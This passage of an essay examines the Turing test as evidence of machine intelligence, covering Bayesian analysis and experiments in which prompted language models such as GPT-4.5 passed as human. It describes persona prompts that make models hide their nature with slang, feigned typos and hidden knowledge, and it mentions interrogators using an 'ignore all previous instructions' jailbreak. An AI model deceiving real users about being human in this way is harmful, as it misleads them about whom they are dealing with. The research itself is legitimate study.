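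French's scoring method has another problem. His interrogator polls people in advance and judges the witness whose ratings are closer to their average to be the human. But few people are close to the average on every question, so a machine that had learned the average answers could easily come closer than a real person with ordinary quirks, and be judged human.

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, the computer scientist Peter Turney (2001) tried some of French's questions on a machine, using a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. He counted how often two expressions appeared within ten words of each other and divided that by how often one of them appeared at all. For "Flugly", he searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". He found one near "actress" on 1 of 12,216 pages that mentioned glamorous actresses, near "accountant" on 4 of 21,682 pages about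 accountants and movies, and near "bear" on 421 of 508,833 pages about teddy bears.

After conversion to a scale from 1 to 10, "Flugly" scored 1 as a name for a Hollywood actress, 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy and 10 for a teddy bear. French had put the three uses in the same order. As musical instruments, banana peels scored 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10. French had suggested 3 or 4 for radios in his original article.

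The method was crude. The one page about an actress concerned an advertising campaign by the Fluid Milk Processors, and the word "Fluffy" may partly explain the success with teddy bears. Turney also wrote the searches himself, although he allowed himself only one attempt at each question, and he checked the answers only with an informal survey. But French had said that a machine that hadn't lived a human life could not give humanlike answers, and Turney needed only to cast doubt on that claim. If such a simple program could extract these associations from text, a language model trained on far more text should do much better.

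Turney nevertheless agrees with French that the test is too strong, because a truly alien intellect would certainly fail it. This seems right. French was probably wrong that machines can't learn our associations without living as we do, but an intelligent machine that had never learned them would still fail. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), French argued that nobody needs a harder test with robots, because typed questions can reveal even physical differences between the witnesses. He also argued that the original test is already "too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence.

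### Passing as a minimum requirement

Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti take almost the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they wrote in 2020 that a machine that fails the test can't be intelligent, but one that passes still may not be.

This reverses Turing's position, and the encyclopedia concludes that they must have a different test in mind. If failing means that the interrogator correctly identifies the machine, the honest machine is a counterexample to their view, and a visitor from another planet would be another. Their claim is more plausible if failing means not being able to give sensible answers to simple questions. Few people would credit a machine with much intelligence if it understood every word of a question about shoes and still answered with nonsense. But some people with severe aphasia can reason and plan but can't hold a conversation, so talking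 sensibly isn't necessary for intelligence.

Their view does have one advantage, which is that it explains how a pass could be evidence of intelligence without proving it, since the machine has passed a test that could have ruled intelligence out. But a pass can be evidence even if failing doesn't rule out intelligence, as long as intelligent machines are more likely to pass than other machines are.

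### How far a pass should change one's mind

James Moor thought the test provides evidence that later discoveries can overturn. One of his examples is a machine that passes but is later found to have been controlled by a hidden person. Oppy and Dowe agree that the evidence is only probable, but they think Moor wrote as if a rigorous test were a single event. In their view, each level of success should raise our confidence by an amount that depends on the length of the games, the skill of the interrogators and human witnesses, and the number of separate games. Turing never said how to calculate this amount.

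Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows what the calculation would involve. Let P(I) be the probability, before the test, that a machine is intelligent, and let P(pass | I) be the probability that it passes if it is intelligent. Then the probability that it is intelligent, given that it has passed, is:

P(I | pass) = P(pass | I) × P(I) / [P(pass | I) × P(I) + P(pass | not I) × P(not I)]

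Suppose a machine passes if it fools interrogators in at least 45 per cent of several hundred two-witness games, and suppose we initially give it a 0.2 probability of being intelligent. Suppose also that the test is so hard that only 5 per cent of intelligent machines and 0.1 per cent of the others pass. These numbers are invented, but they fit Turing's idea of a test that many thinking machines would fail.

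Of 10,000 such machines, about 2,000 would be intelligent, and 100 of those would pass. Of the 8,000 that are not intelligent, 8 would pass. So 100 of the 108 machines that pass are intelligent, and a pass raises the probability of intelligence from 0.2 to about 0.93. Of the 9,892 machines that fail, 1,900 are intelligent, so a failure lowers the probability only to about 0.19.

How strongly a pass supports intelligence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, not on how high they are. In this example, a pass is strong evidence because intelligent machines are 50 times as likely to pass as unintelligent ones, even though 95 per cent of intelligent machines fail. If no unintelligent machine could pass, a pass would raise the probability of intelligence to 1, and passing would be sufficient to show intelligence. If every intelligent machine passed, a failure would lower that probability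 to 0, as Floridi and Chiriatti's view requires.

People who agree about the pass rates can still disagree about whether a machine that passes is intelligent, because they may have started with different beliefs. Someone who first put the chance of intelligence at 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 1 in 20 after the same pass. Someone who was certain that no computer program could be intelligent would not change their mind, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. This explains some of the quarrels over machines that pass.

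### Why failing can't show nothing

If passing is evidence for intelligence, failing must be evidence against it. The probability before the test has to equal the average of the two possible probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(I) = P(pass) × P(I | pass) + P(fail) × P(I | fail)

In the example, this is 0.0108 × 0.926 + 0.9892 × 0.192, which comes to 0.2. An average lies between the numbers that go into it. So if both results are possible and a pass would raise the probability above 0.2, a failure must lower it below 0.2.

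Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that name. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a confessor to women accused of witchcraft. Spee saw that if an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from escaping. Fleeing and staying can't both be evidence of guilt. Likewise, a sceptic who takes a machine's failure as evidence that it can't think has to accept that a pass would have been at least slight evidence that it can.

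So "failing shows nothing" can't be exactly true of a test if passing it shows something, but it can be very close to true. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, also by Yudkowsky, gives the example of fossils, which form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is only very weak evidence that a creature never existed. *Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence As a Limit* makes the point mathematically, using the example of a suspect's confession. If guilty people rarely confess, a confession can be strong evidence of guilt even though its absence is almost no evidence of innocence.

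The Turing test works the same way if it is hard enough. Suppose only 1 in 2,000 intelligent machines passed, and 1 in 100,000 of the others. A pass would still raise the probability of intelligence from 0.2 to 0.93, because intelligent machines are 50 times as likely to pass. A failure would lower it only to about 0.1999. French believed that practically nothing could pass without having lived a human life, so he had good reason to say that failing proves nothing. But the easier the test is for intelligent machines, the less reasonable it is to ignore a failure.

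A failure can also show nothing if it has a known cause that is irrelevant to intelligence. Suppose we know before the test that a machine always admits to being a machine. It will fail whether or not it is intelligent, so its failure can't change the probability that it is intelligent. This doesn't break the rule above, which assumes that the machine had some chance of passing. A failure caused by a power cut also shows nothing. But if a machine fails because it forgot what the interrogator said a minute earlier, the failure still counts as evidence against its intelligence.

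Under the rule, failing lowers the probability of intelligence on average, but some kinds of failure can raise it. Suppose interrogators exposed 400 of the 9,892 failing machines because the machines knew too much or calculated too well, and 300 of those 400 were intelligent. Failing in that way would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.75, while failing in any other way would lower it to about 0.17. Someone who wants to know whether a machine is intelligent should therefore read the conversations in which it failed, not just the verdict. A machine that admits it is a machine and then solves a new problem provides better evidence of intelligence than one that passes by avoiding every question.

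The human witness can also lose the game, so the verdict alone can be weak evidence about a witness's intelligence. Hayes and Ford objected that interrogators have to call one witness a machine, so if both witnesses were people, half of humanity would fail. Oppy and Dowe answer that losing the game doesn't show that a person lacks intelligence. They are right, because we already know so much about people's intelligence that one interrogator's mistake barely matters. A new machine's failure can matter more because we usually know less about the machine.

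### Machines built to pass

The pass rates also depend on what the builders were trying to do. A driving test on a fixed route might be a good test of driving until instructors learn the route and teach nothing else. After that, many poor drivers pass the same test, and a licence becomes weaker evidence that someone can drive well.

Suppose companies start building machines specifically to fool interrogators, and get so good at it that 50 per cent of intelligent machines and 40 per cent of the others pass. If 2,000 out of 10,000 machines are again intelligent, 1,000 intelligent machines pass and so do 3,200 others. A pass now raises the probability that a machine is intelligent from 0.2 to only about 0.24 (1,000 out of 4,200), compared with 0.93 before.

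A failure now lowers the probability to about 0.17, a larger drop than when hardly anything passed. The difference between the two results has almost disappeared. Both are weak evidence, because so many unintelligent machines pass and half of the intelligent ones fail.

Preparation weakens a pass as evidence of intelligence when it helps unintelligent machines more than intelligent ones. Here it made intelligent machines 10 times as likely to pass and unintelligent ones 400 times. If it had made both 10 times as likely, a pass would be just as strong evidence as before. Such a gap can easily arise, since a builder who wants only to win will look for whatever fools people most easily. A machine built to plan bus routes that passed without special preparation would be much more impressive than one with a team working on its jokes and typing errors.

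According to the encyclopedia, the programs entered for the Loebner Prize were designed only to beat that year's other programs, and nobody expected their tricks to lead to a machine that could really pass. The philosopher Nicola Damassino proposed replacing the Turing test with one that also scores witnesses on how well and how efficiently they carry out an enquiry, because the original attracts projects aimed mainly at fooling judges. Oppy and Dowe answer that this is a problem with contests and prizes, not with the test.

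Their answer is convincing only for a test so demanding that no simple trick can pass it. Oppy and Dowe assume such a test when they discuss Keith Gunderson, who compared Turing to a salesman who calls his vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. Much like Dennett, they find it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the imitation game and bad at everything else. That is plausible for long games with skilled interrogators. But in a short game with casual interrogators, a machine may need little more than small talk, and builders who know this will concentrate on it.

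Playing more games deals with the objection that a machine could pass by luck, which the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised in 1994, but a trick that works because most interrogators ask the same questions will still work in the next hundred games.

Better questions help more. Suppose interrogators ask for things the builders couldn't have prepared for, and the pass rates fall from 50 to 20 per cent for intelligent machines and from 40 to 1 per cent for the others. Of 2,000 intelligent machines and 8,000 others, 400 and 80 would then pass, so a pass raises the probability that a machine is intelligent from 0.2 to about 0.83. Fewer intelligent machines pass than before, but a pass is much stronger evidence of intelligence.

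## What the experiments have measured

Interrogators in real Turing tests have rarely asked questions that only an intelligent machine could answer. Most make small talk and judge by the witness's style. Experimenters have still learned a good deal about why people mistake a machine for a person, and since 2024 some of the machines they tested have been very hard to tell from people.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

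ELIZA's users in the 1960s knew they were typing to a program, so their attachment to it wasn't a pass by any criterion. Researchers more deliberately tested PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a person with paranoia. Psychiatrists had trouble telling its interviews from those of real patients, but odd answers are weak evidence that a supposedly paranoid patient is a program.

The Loebner Prize contests ran from 1991 to 2019, and no program passed by the organisers' own standard. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) lists the usual complaints: the contests rewarded deception and ELIZA-style gimmicks, and untrained judges had to decide quickly under tight restrictions.

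In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, the program posing as a thirteen-year-old from Ukraine, had passed the test at an event in London. It had fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations, which met the organisers' criterion of 30 per cent. They took that figure from Turing's forecast, not from the rules of his test. The margin was also thin, since a program that fools a quarter of interrogators on average will fool at least 10 out of 30 about one time in five.

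The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the program relied on evasion and jokes, which hid how little it understood. He proposed a different test, in which a program watches a television programme or online video it has never seen and answers questions about it, without having to pretend to be anybody.

### GPT-4 and a single witness

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment, which the contests had lacked. The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and divided them into five groups. One group served as human witnesses. Each person in the other four groups had one five-minute text conversation with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person, and then said whether the witness was human.

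The experiment included ELIZA because Marcus, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and others had warned that people readily see human qualities in very simple programs. If interrogators couldn't tell that a program from the 1960s was a machine, their failure to identify GPT-4 as one would mean little.

Language models need a prompt, a set of written instructions they receive before the conversation. In their prompt, Jones and Bergen told the GPT models to act like a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. They also told the models not to know too much, especially about languages and maths. The two researchers had tried many prompts in an earlier study and adapted the one that fooled people most often.

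Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent, ELIZA in 22 per cent and real people in only 67 per cent. The interrogators don't seem to have been guessing, since those who took GPT-4 for a person were 73 per cent confident on average.

Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's result as a pass because interrogators did no better than chance at recognising it. But when an interrogator questions a single witness, the better standard is how often interrogators judge real people to be human. GPT-4 failed by that standard, scoring 13 percentage points lower than people did, a statistically significant difference.

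### A person and a model side by side

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) avoided this problem by having each interrogator talk to a person and a machine at the same time. They first reported the main results in 2025. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each played up to eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as witness. The interrogator talked to both witnesses on a split screen for five minutes and then chose which one was the person. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

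The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama each played some games with a basic prompt and others with a persona prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the players' instructions, recent news and other things that participants would know. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knew about internet culture and used slang.

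The table shows how often, in per cent, interrogators chose each machine over the real person.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators did not do significantly better than chance. Both models passed with the persona, and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people in both groups. Llama won 49 of its 108 games with the students, which is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 55 per cent. Its pass in that group may only mean that there were too few games to detect a difference from chance.

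Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with a fixed time of fifteen minutes and 205 new participants from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The conversations were nearly three times as long, with a median of 22 messages. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person in 59 per cent of games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. In the five-minute games, Prolific participants had chosen Llama 65 per cent of the time and ELIZA 27 per cent. The extra ten minutes may have helped interrogators identify both systems slightly more often, but drops of this size could also be due to chance. GPT-5 did less well than GPT-4.5 had, but it is hard to say why because the model and the length of the games both changed.

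### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and sonnets. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, asking about the witness's day or job, and probed opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, including questions about current events. A game could count in more than one category.

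The reason interrogators gave most often for their verdicts was linguistic style, such as a typing error or a more human choice of words, followed by how smoothly the conversation went. Many cited a gut feeling. A witness's lack of knowledge was among the reasons that most often accompanied a correct verdict. One interrogator said that any AI should have known what the witness didn't.

In these tests, not knowing an answer was a good sign that the witness was a person, whereas in an exam it usually loses marks. The 2024 prompt allowed for this by telling GPT-4 to play down its maths, so an interrogator who set it a difficult sum was testing how well it followed an instruction to seem ordinary.

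Some questions helped interrogators tell people from machines. In 2024, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who asked about logic or maths reached the right verdict 78 per cent of the time, and those who asked about human experiences 75 per cent. In the later study, questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models can learn from so much writing about love or the feel of the wind. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. These tactics were rare, and the people who used them may have been better interrogators anyway. The tactics also reveal little about intelligence, because a person who receives a row of random letters will probably be puzzled, and a model that responds differently can be identified without having failed at anything difficult.

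The program ELIZA beat a real person in nearly a quarter of its games. Some interrogators may have been careless, but others chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Polite and helpful chatbots had shaped their idea of what AI is like, and ELIZA didn't fit it.

### When the person loses

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games. Each game had two witnesses, a person and a machine, so in those 185 games the interrogator decided that the real person's messages came from the machine. GPT-4.5 therefore met even the criterion that a machine must do better than chance.

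Rahimov and colleagues conclude that an experiment with such a result can't have been done correctly, since a machine should never outperform people at being human. They are right that a score of 73 per cent does not make the machine indistinguishable from a person. Anyone who always reversed the interrogator's verdict would have correctly identified the machine 73 per cent of the time, so the interrogators must have noticed some difference between the witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

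A machine can be judged human more often than real people are, even in a sound experiment, because interrogators can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write. Jones and Bergen suggest that GPT-4.5 matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than the actual people did, or departed further from their idea of a machine. They add that people also differ from one another in this respect. If two people competed as witnesses, the one with the more convincing manner would tend to win, and nobody would infer that the other was less human. The human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who used slang.

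So the person's loss is no evidence of how intelligent they are, and a machine's win by the same verdict can't be much evidence of how intelligent it is. The verdicts may also change even if the machines don't. Interrogators in 2024 already mistook one real person in three for an AI, and they are likely to become more suspicious as they get used to machines that write well.

### The same model with and without a persona

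Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73 to 36 per cent, and Llama's fell from 56 to 38. Both models clearly failed among the students. The Prolific results were less clear. Neither model did significantly worse than chance, but each played only 70 to 76 games.

GPT-4.5 was the same network with or without the persona, so it could do the same mathematics and had been trained on the same books. If the win rate measured intelligence, a paragraph about slang and shyness would have doubled the model's intelligence, and GPT-4o would have been no more intelligent than ELIZA, which had no knowledge of anything.

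Most of the difference in win rate must come from the persona improving how the model came across, since being introverted and using slang aren't part of reasoning well. Instructions can improve performance on real tests of ability too. A model may do better in a maths exam if somebody tells it to check each step, but the exam still measures mathematical ability because checking each step is part of doing mathematics well.

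Some of the difference may reflect a real limitation in the models. Without the persona prompt, a model had to work out for itself how an ordinary person would behave in the game, which takes some understanding of people. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take.

A newer model seems to have managed this step, writing the advice that previously had to come from a researcher. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told a model roughly what their experiment was for and asked it to write its own prompt for a Turing test in Finnish. The prompt described a Finn between 18 and 35 who aimed to seem like a credible ordinary person rather than intelligent or helpful. It recommended incomplete sentences, evasive answers and forgotten details, and warned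 against lists, constant friendly agreement and understanding everything too quickly. ChatGPT 5.2 then passed using this prompt. However, the model may have picked up some of the advice from published accounts of earlier tests, and writing a prompt when asked isn't the same as adopting a suitable manner unasked.

Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a persona invalidates the pass. Every AI system depends on instructions of some kind, including ELIZA with its script. Without a prompt, a language model would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt, and it would be strange to count that model's pass as real but not the prompted model's.

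### Whether cheap tricks are enough

A more serious objection is that the persona won through superficial tricks, using vocabulary and grammar that people don't expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen accept that interrogators' interest in style gives this some support. But they argue that, although a model can fail for superficial reasons, it can't succeed by such tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with.

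If an interrogator decides entirely by style, the witness with the more convincing style wins, and having a real person for comparison doesn't change that. In the Finnish experiment, judges cited colloquial language in 23 assessments, always as a sign of a human author. Only two of those assessments were correct and 15 were wrong, because the colloquial answer usually came from the model.

Jones and Bergen have a stronger case if the claim is that style works only when a model can already hold a sensible conversation. One could test this by giving the persona to a much weaker model and seeing how well it did. They didn't do this, but Rahimov and colleagues did something similar.

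Another study used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the Llama in Jones and Bergen's study. Its persona prompt asked for typing errors, hesitation, sarcasm and occasional emoji. In five-minute, two-witness tests, interrogators chose the small model over the person in 9 of 31 games (29 per cent) with the persona and 2 of 29 without it. They chose the large Llama with its persona in 56 per cent of games. The comparison is rough because the prompts, participants and payments all differed, but it suggests that a persona can't make up for a weak model.

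Scoring well seems to require following a conversation, a real ability that ELIZA lacked. But once a model can do this, its manner probably decides whether it wins.

### Stricter rules

Rahimov and colleagues mainly wanted to show that the design of a Turing test affects its result, so they ran the same model through an easy version and a demanding one. In the easy version, a participant chatted for two minutes with one witness, which was always the machine. In the demanding version, a participant had five minutes to question two witnesses, one human and one machine. A quiz filtered out inattentive people, each person kept the same role throughout, and both the interrogator and the human witness earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

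When the model had no persona, interrogators were right 68 per cent of the time in the easy version and 93 per cent in the demanding one. With the persona, they were right 44 and 71 per cent of the time. Rahimov and colleagues conclude that the Turing test is still useful as long as experimenters keep making it harder. They propose much longer tests with experienced interrogators, expert witnesses, and tasks such as writing software.

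Their numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Nobody in the easy version talked to a person, so an interrogator who called every witness a machine would have scored 100 per cent. The scores therefore reflect suspicion as well as perceptiveness. The two versions also differed in length, payment, number of witnesses and screening, so it is impossible to tell what helped. And 22 correct verdicts out of 31 is very close to the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast; one more mistake would have brought the interrogators' accuracy against the small model below it.

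They also criticise Jones and Bergen's experiment because the conversations were short, participants switched between roles, and nobody received a bonus for being right. Interrogators got worse over successive rounds, and about a quarter of them chose ELIZA as the human. The fifteen-minute test addresses some of these criticisms, since the conversations were longer, 83 per cent of verdicts about ELIZA were correct, and the modern models still passed. It doesn't address the lack of rewards, and Jones and Bergen agree that incentives, practice with feedback, or experts in AI or psychology might make a difference.

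Other researchers had got very different results with older models. Rahimov and colleagues cite a test by Temtsin and colleagues in which interrogators had unlimited time and identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97 per cent of games. They also cite a series of ten seven-minute tests in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. They attribute the first result to the longer conversations, but this is less likely now that newer models with a persona have passed longer tests too. The choice of model and prompt probably mattered more.

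### New tests in 2026

Before running their Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that it would expose the machine, because models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written standard, and Finns use AI more than most Europeans. The prediction was wrong. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 of the final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

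Those games were long, but judges asked only about five questions each. The sample was also small, and being right 17 times out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy as high as about two thirds. The experimenters also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that length wouldn't give it away. Judges were wrong more often than right when they went by language. They did better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings, or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

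In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer was to stop worrying about what others think, and the other was to take up exercise earlier and buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge picked the first as the human's because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, but the machine had written it. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and that the result depends partly on what the judges believe AI can do. They don't regard this as a trivial skill. Sociologists have long used the same game with people, and even second-generation Somali Finns who grew up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

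If judges can't tell a person from an AI, the two may not differ, or the judges may be missing the difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with more than 3,800 human judges. Each judge read a short story about something like irony or deception, followed by one answer from a person and one from a GPT model, and had to pick out either the human's answer or the AI's. On a standard scale where 0 means guessing, judges looking for the AI's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. Judges looking for the human's answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5.

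GPT-5 was much harder to recognise, but the answers still contained clues that people overlooked. A simple statistical model that measured features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could separate GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than people were, scoring about 2 on the same scale.

The figures come from single written answers, not conversations, so they may not apply to a Turing test. But they suggest that a pass can reflect the limits of human readers, and that better readers wouldn't make the test a better measure of intelligence. GPT-5 was identifiable largely by its heavier punctuation and lack of typing errors. An interrogator who learned to spot these would catch more machines without finding out how well any of them had understood the story.

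Speech gives interrogators more evidence than text does. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI models that judged the same recordings averaged 45 per cent. But Turing had good reason to keep voices out of the game, since a machine with an unnatural voice may still give good answers.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test that had even less to do with intelligence. A machine had to imitate one of the researchers in front of his or her friends and colleagues, using ten years of the researcher's private messages. Interrogators preferred the machine to a friend imitating the same researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and preferred the real researcher to the machine in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. Even a clear win would have shown only that the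 machine did a better impression than the friends, not that it was more intelligent.

### Ability without a disguise

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is best seen as "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test of humanlikeness", which here means resemblance to what interrogators expect of a person. They think seeming human became less closely tied to intelligence as machines improved. In 1950, it was reasonable to suppose that machines would struggle to seem human mainly because they lacked intelligence. Computers have since become so good at arithmetic and chess that skill at either is more likely to make people suspect they are talking to a machine.

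In a 2024 article in *Science*, Mitchell drew a similar lesson from the history of AI. People once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and they were wrong. She argued that fluent language isn't conclusive proof of general intelligence either.

Jones and Bergen still think the test provides some evidence about intelligence, alongside other kinds. Most AI benchmarks are fixed lists of questions, which a model may have seen in training, whereas an interrogator can follow up on any answer and look for weak points. This is an advantage only if interrogators use it, and in most of these games they asked about the witness's day.

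Researchers can learn more about a machine's reasoning by openly giving it hard problems than by running a Turing test. Language models were doing research-level mathematics by 2026, and showing this did not require a Turing test. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and it is equally valid whether a person or a machine wrote it. A new proof is evidence only of mathematical ability, since its author might still be bad at explaining it or at noticing that a listener is lost. A machine that had proved new theorems would still fail the imitation game immediately if it truthfully said that it was an AI.
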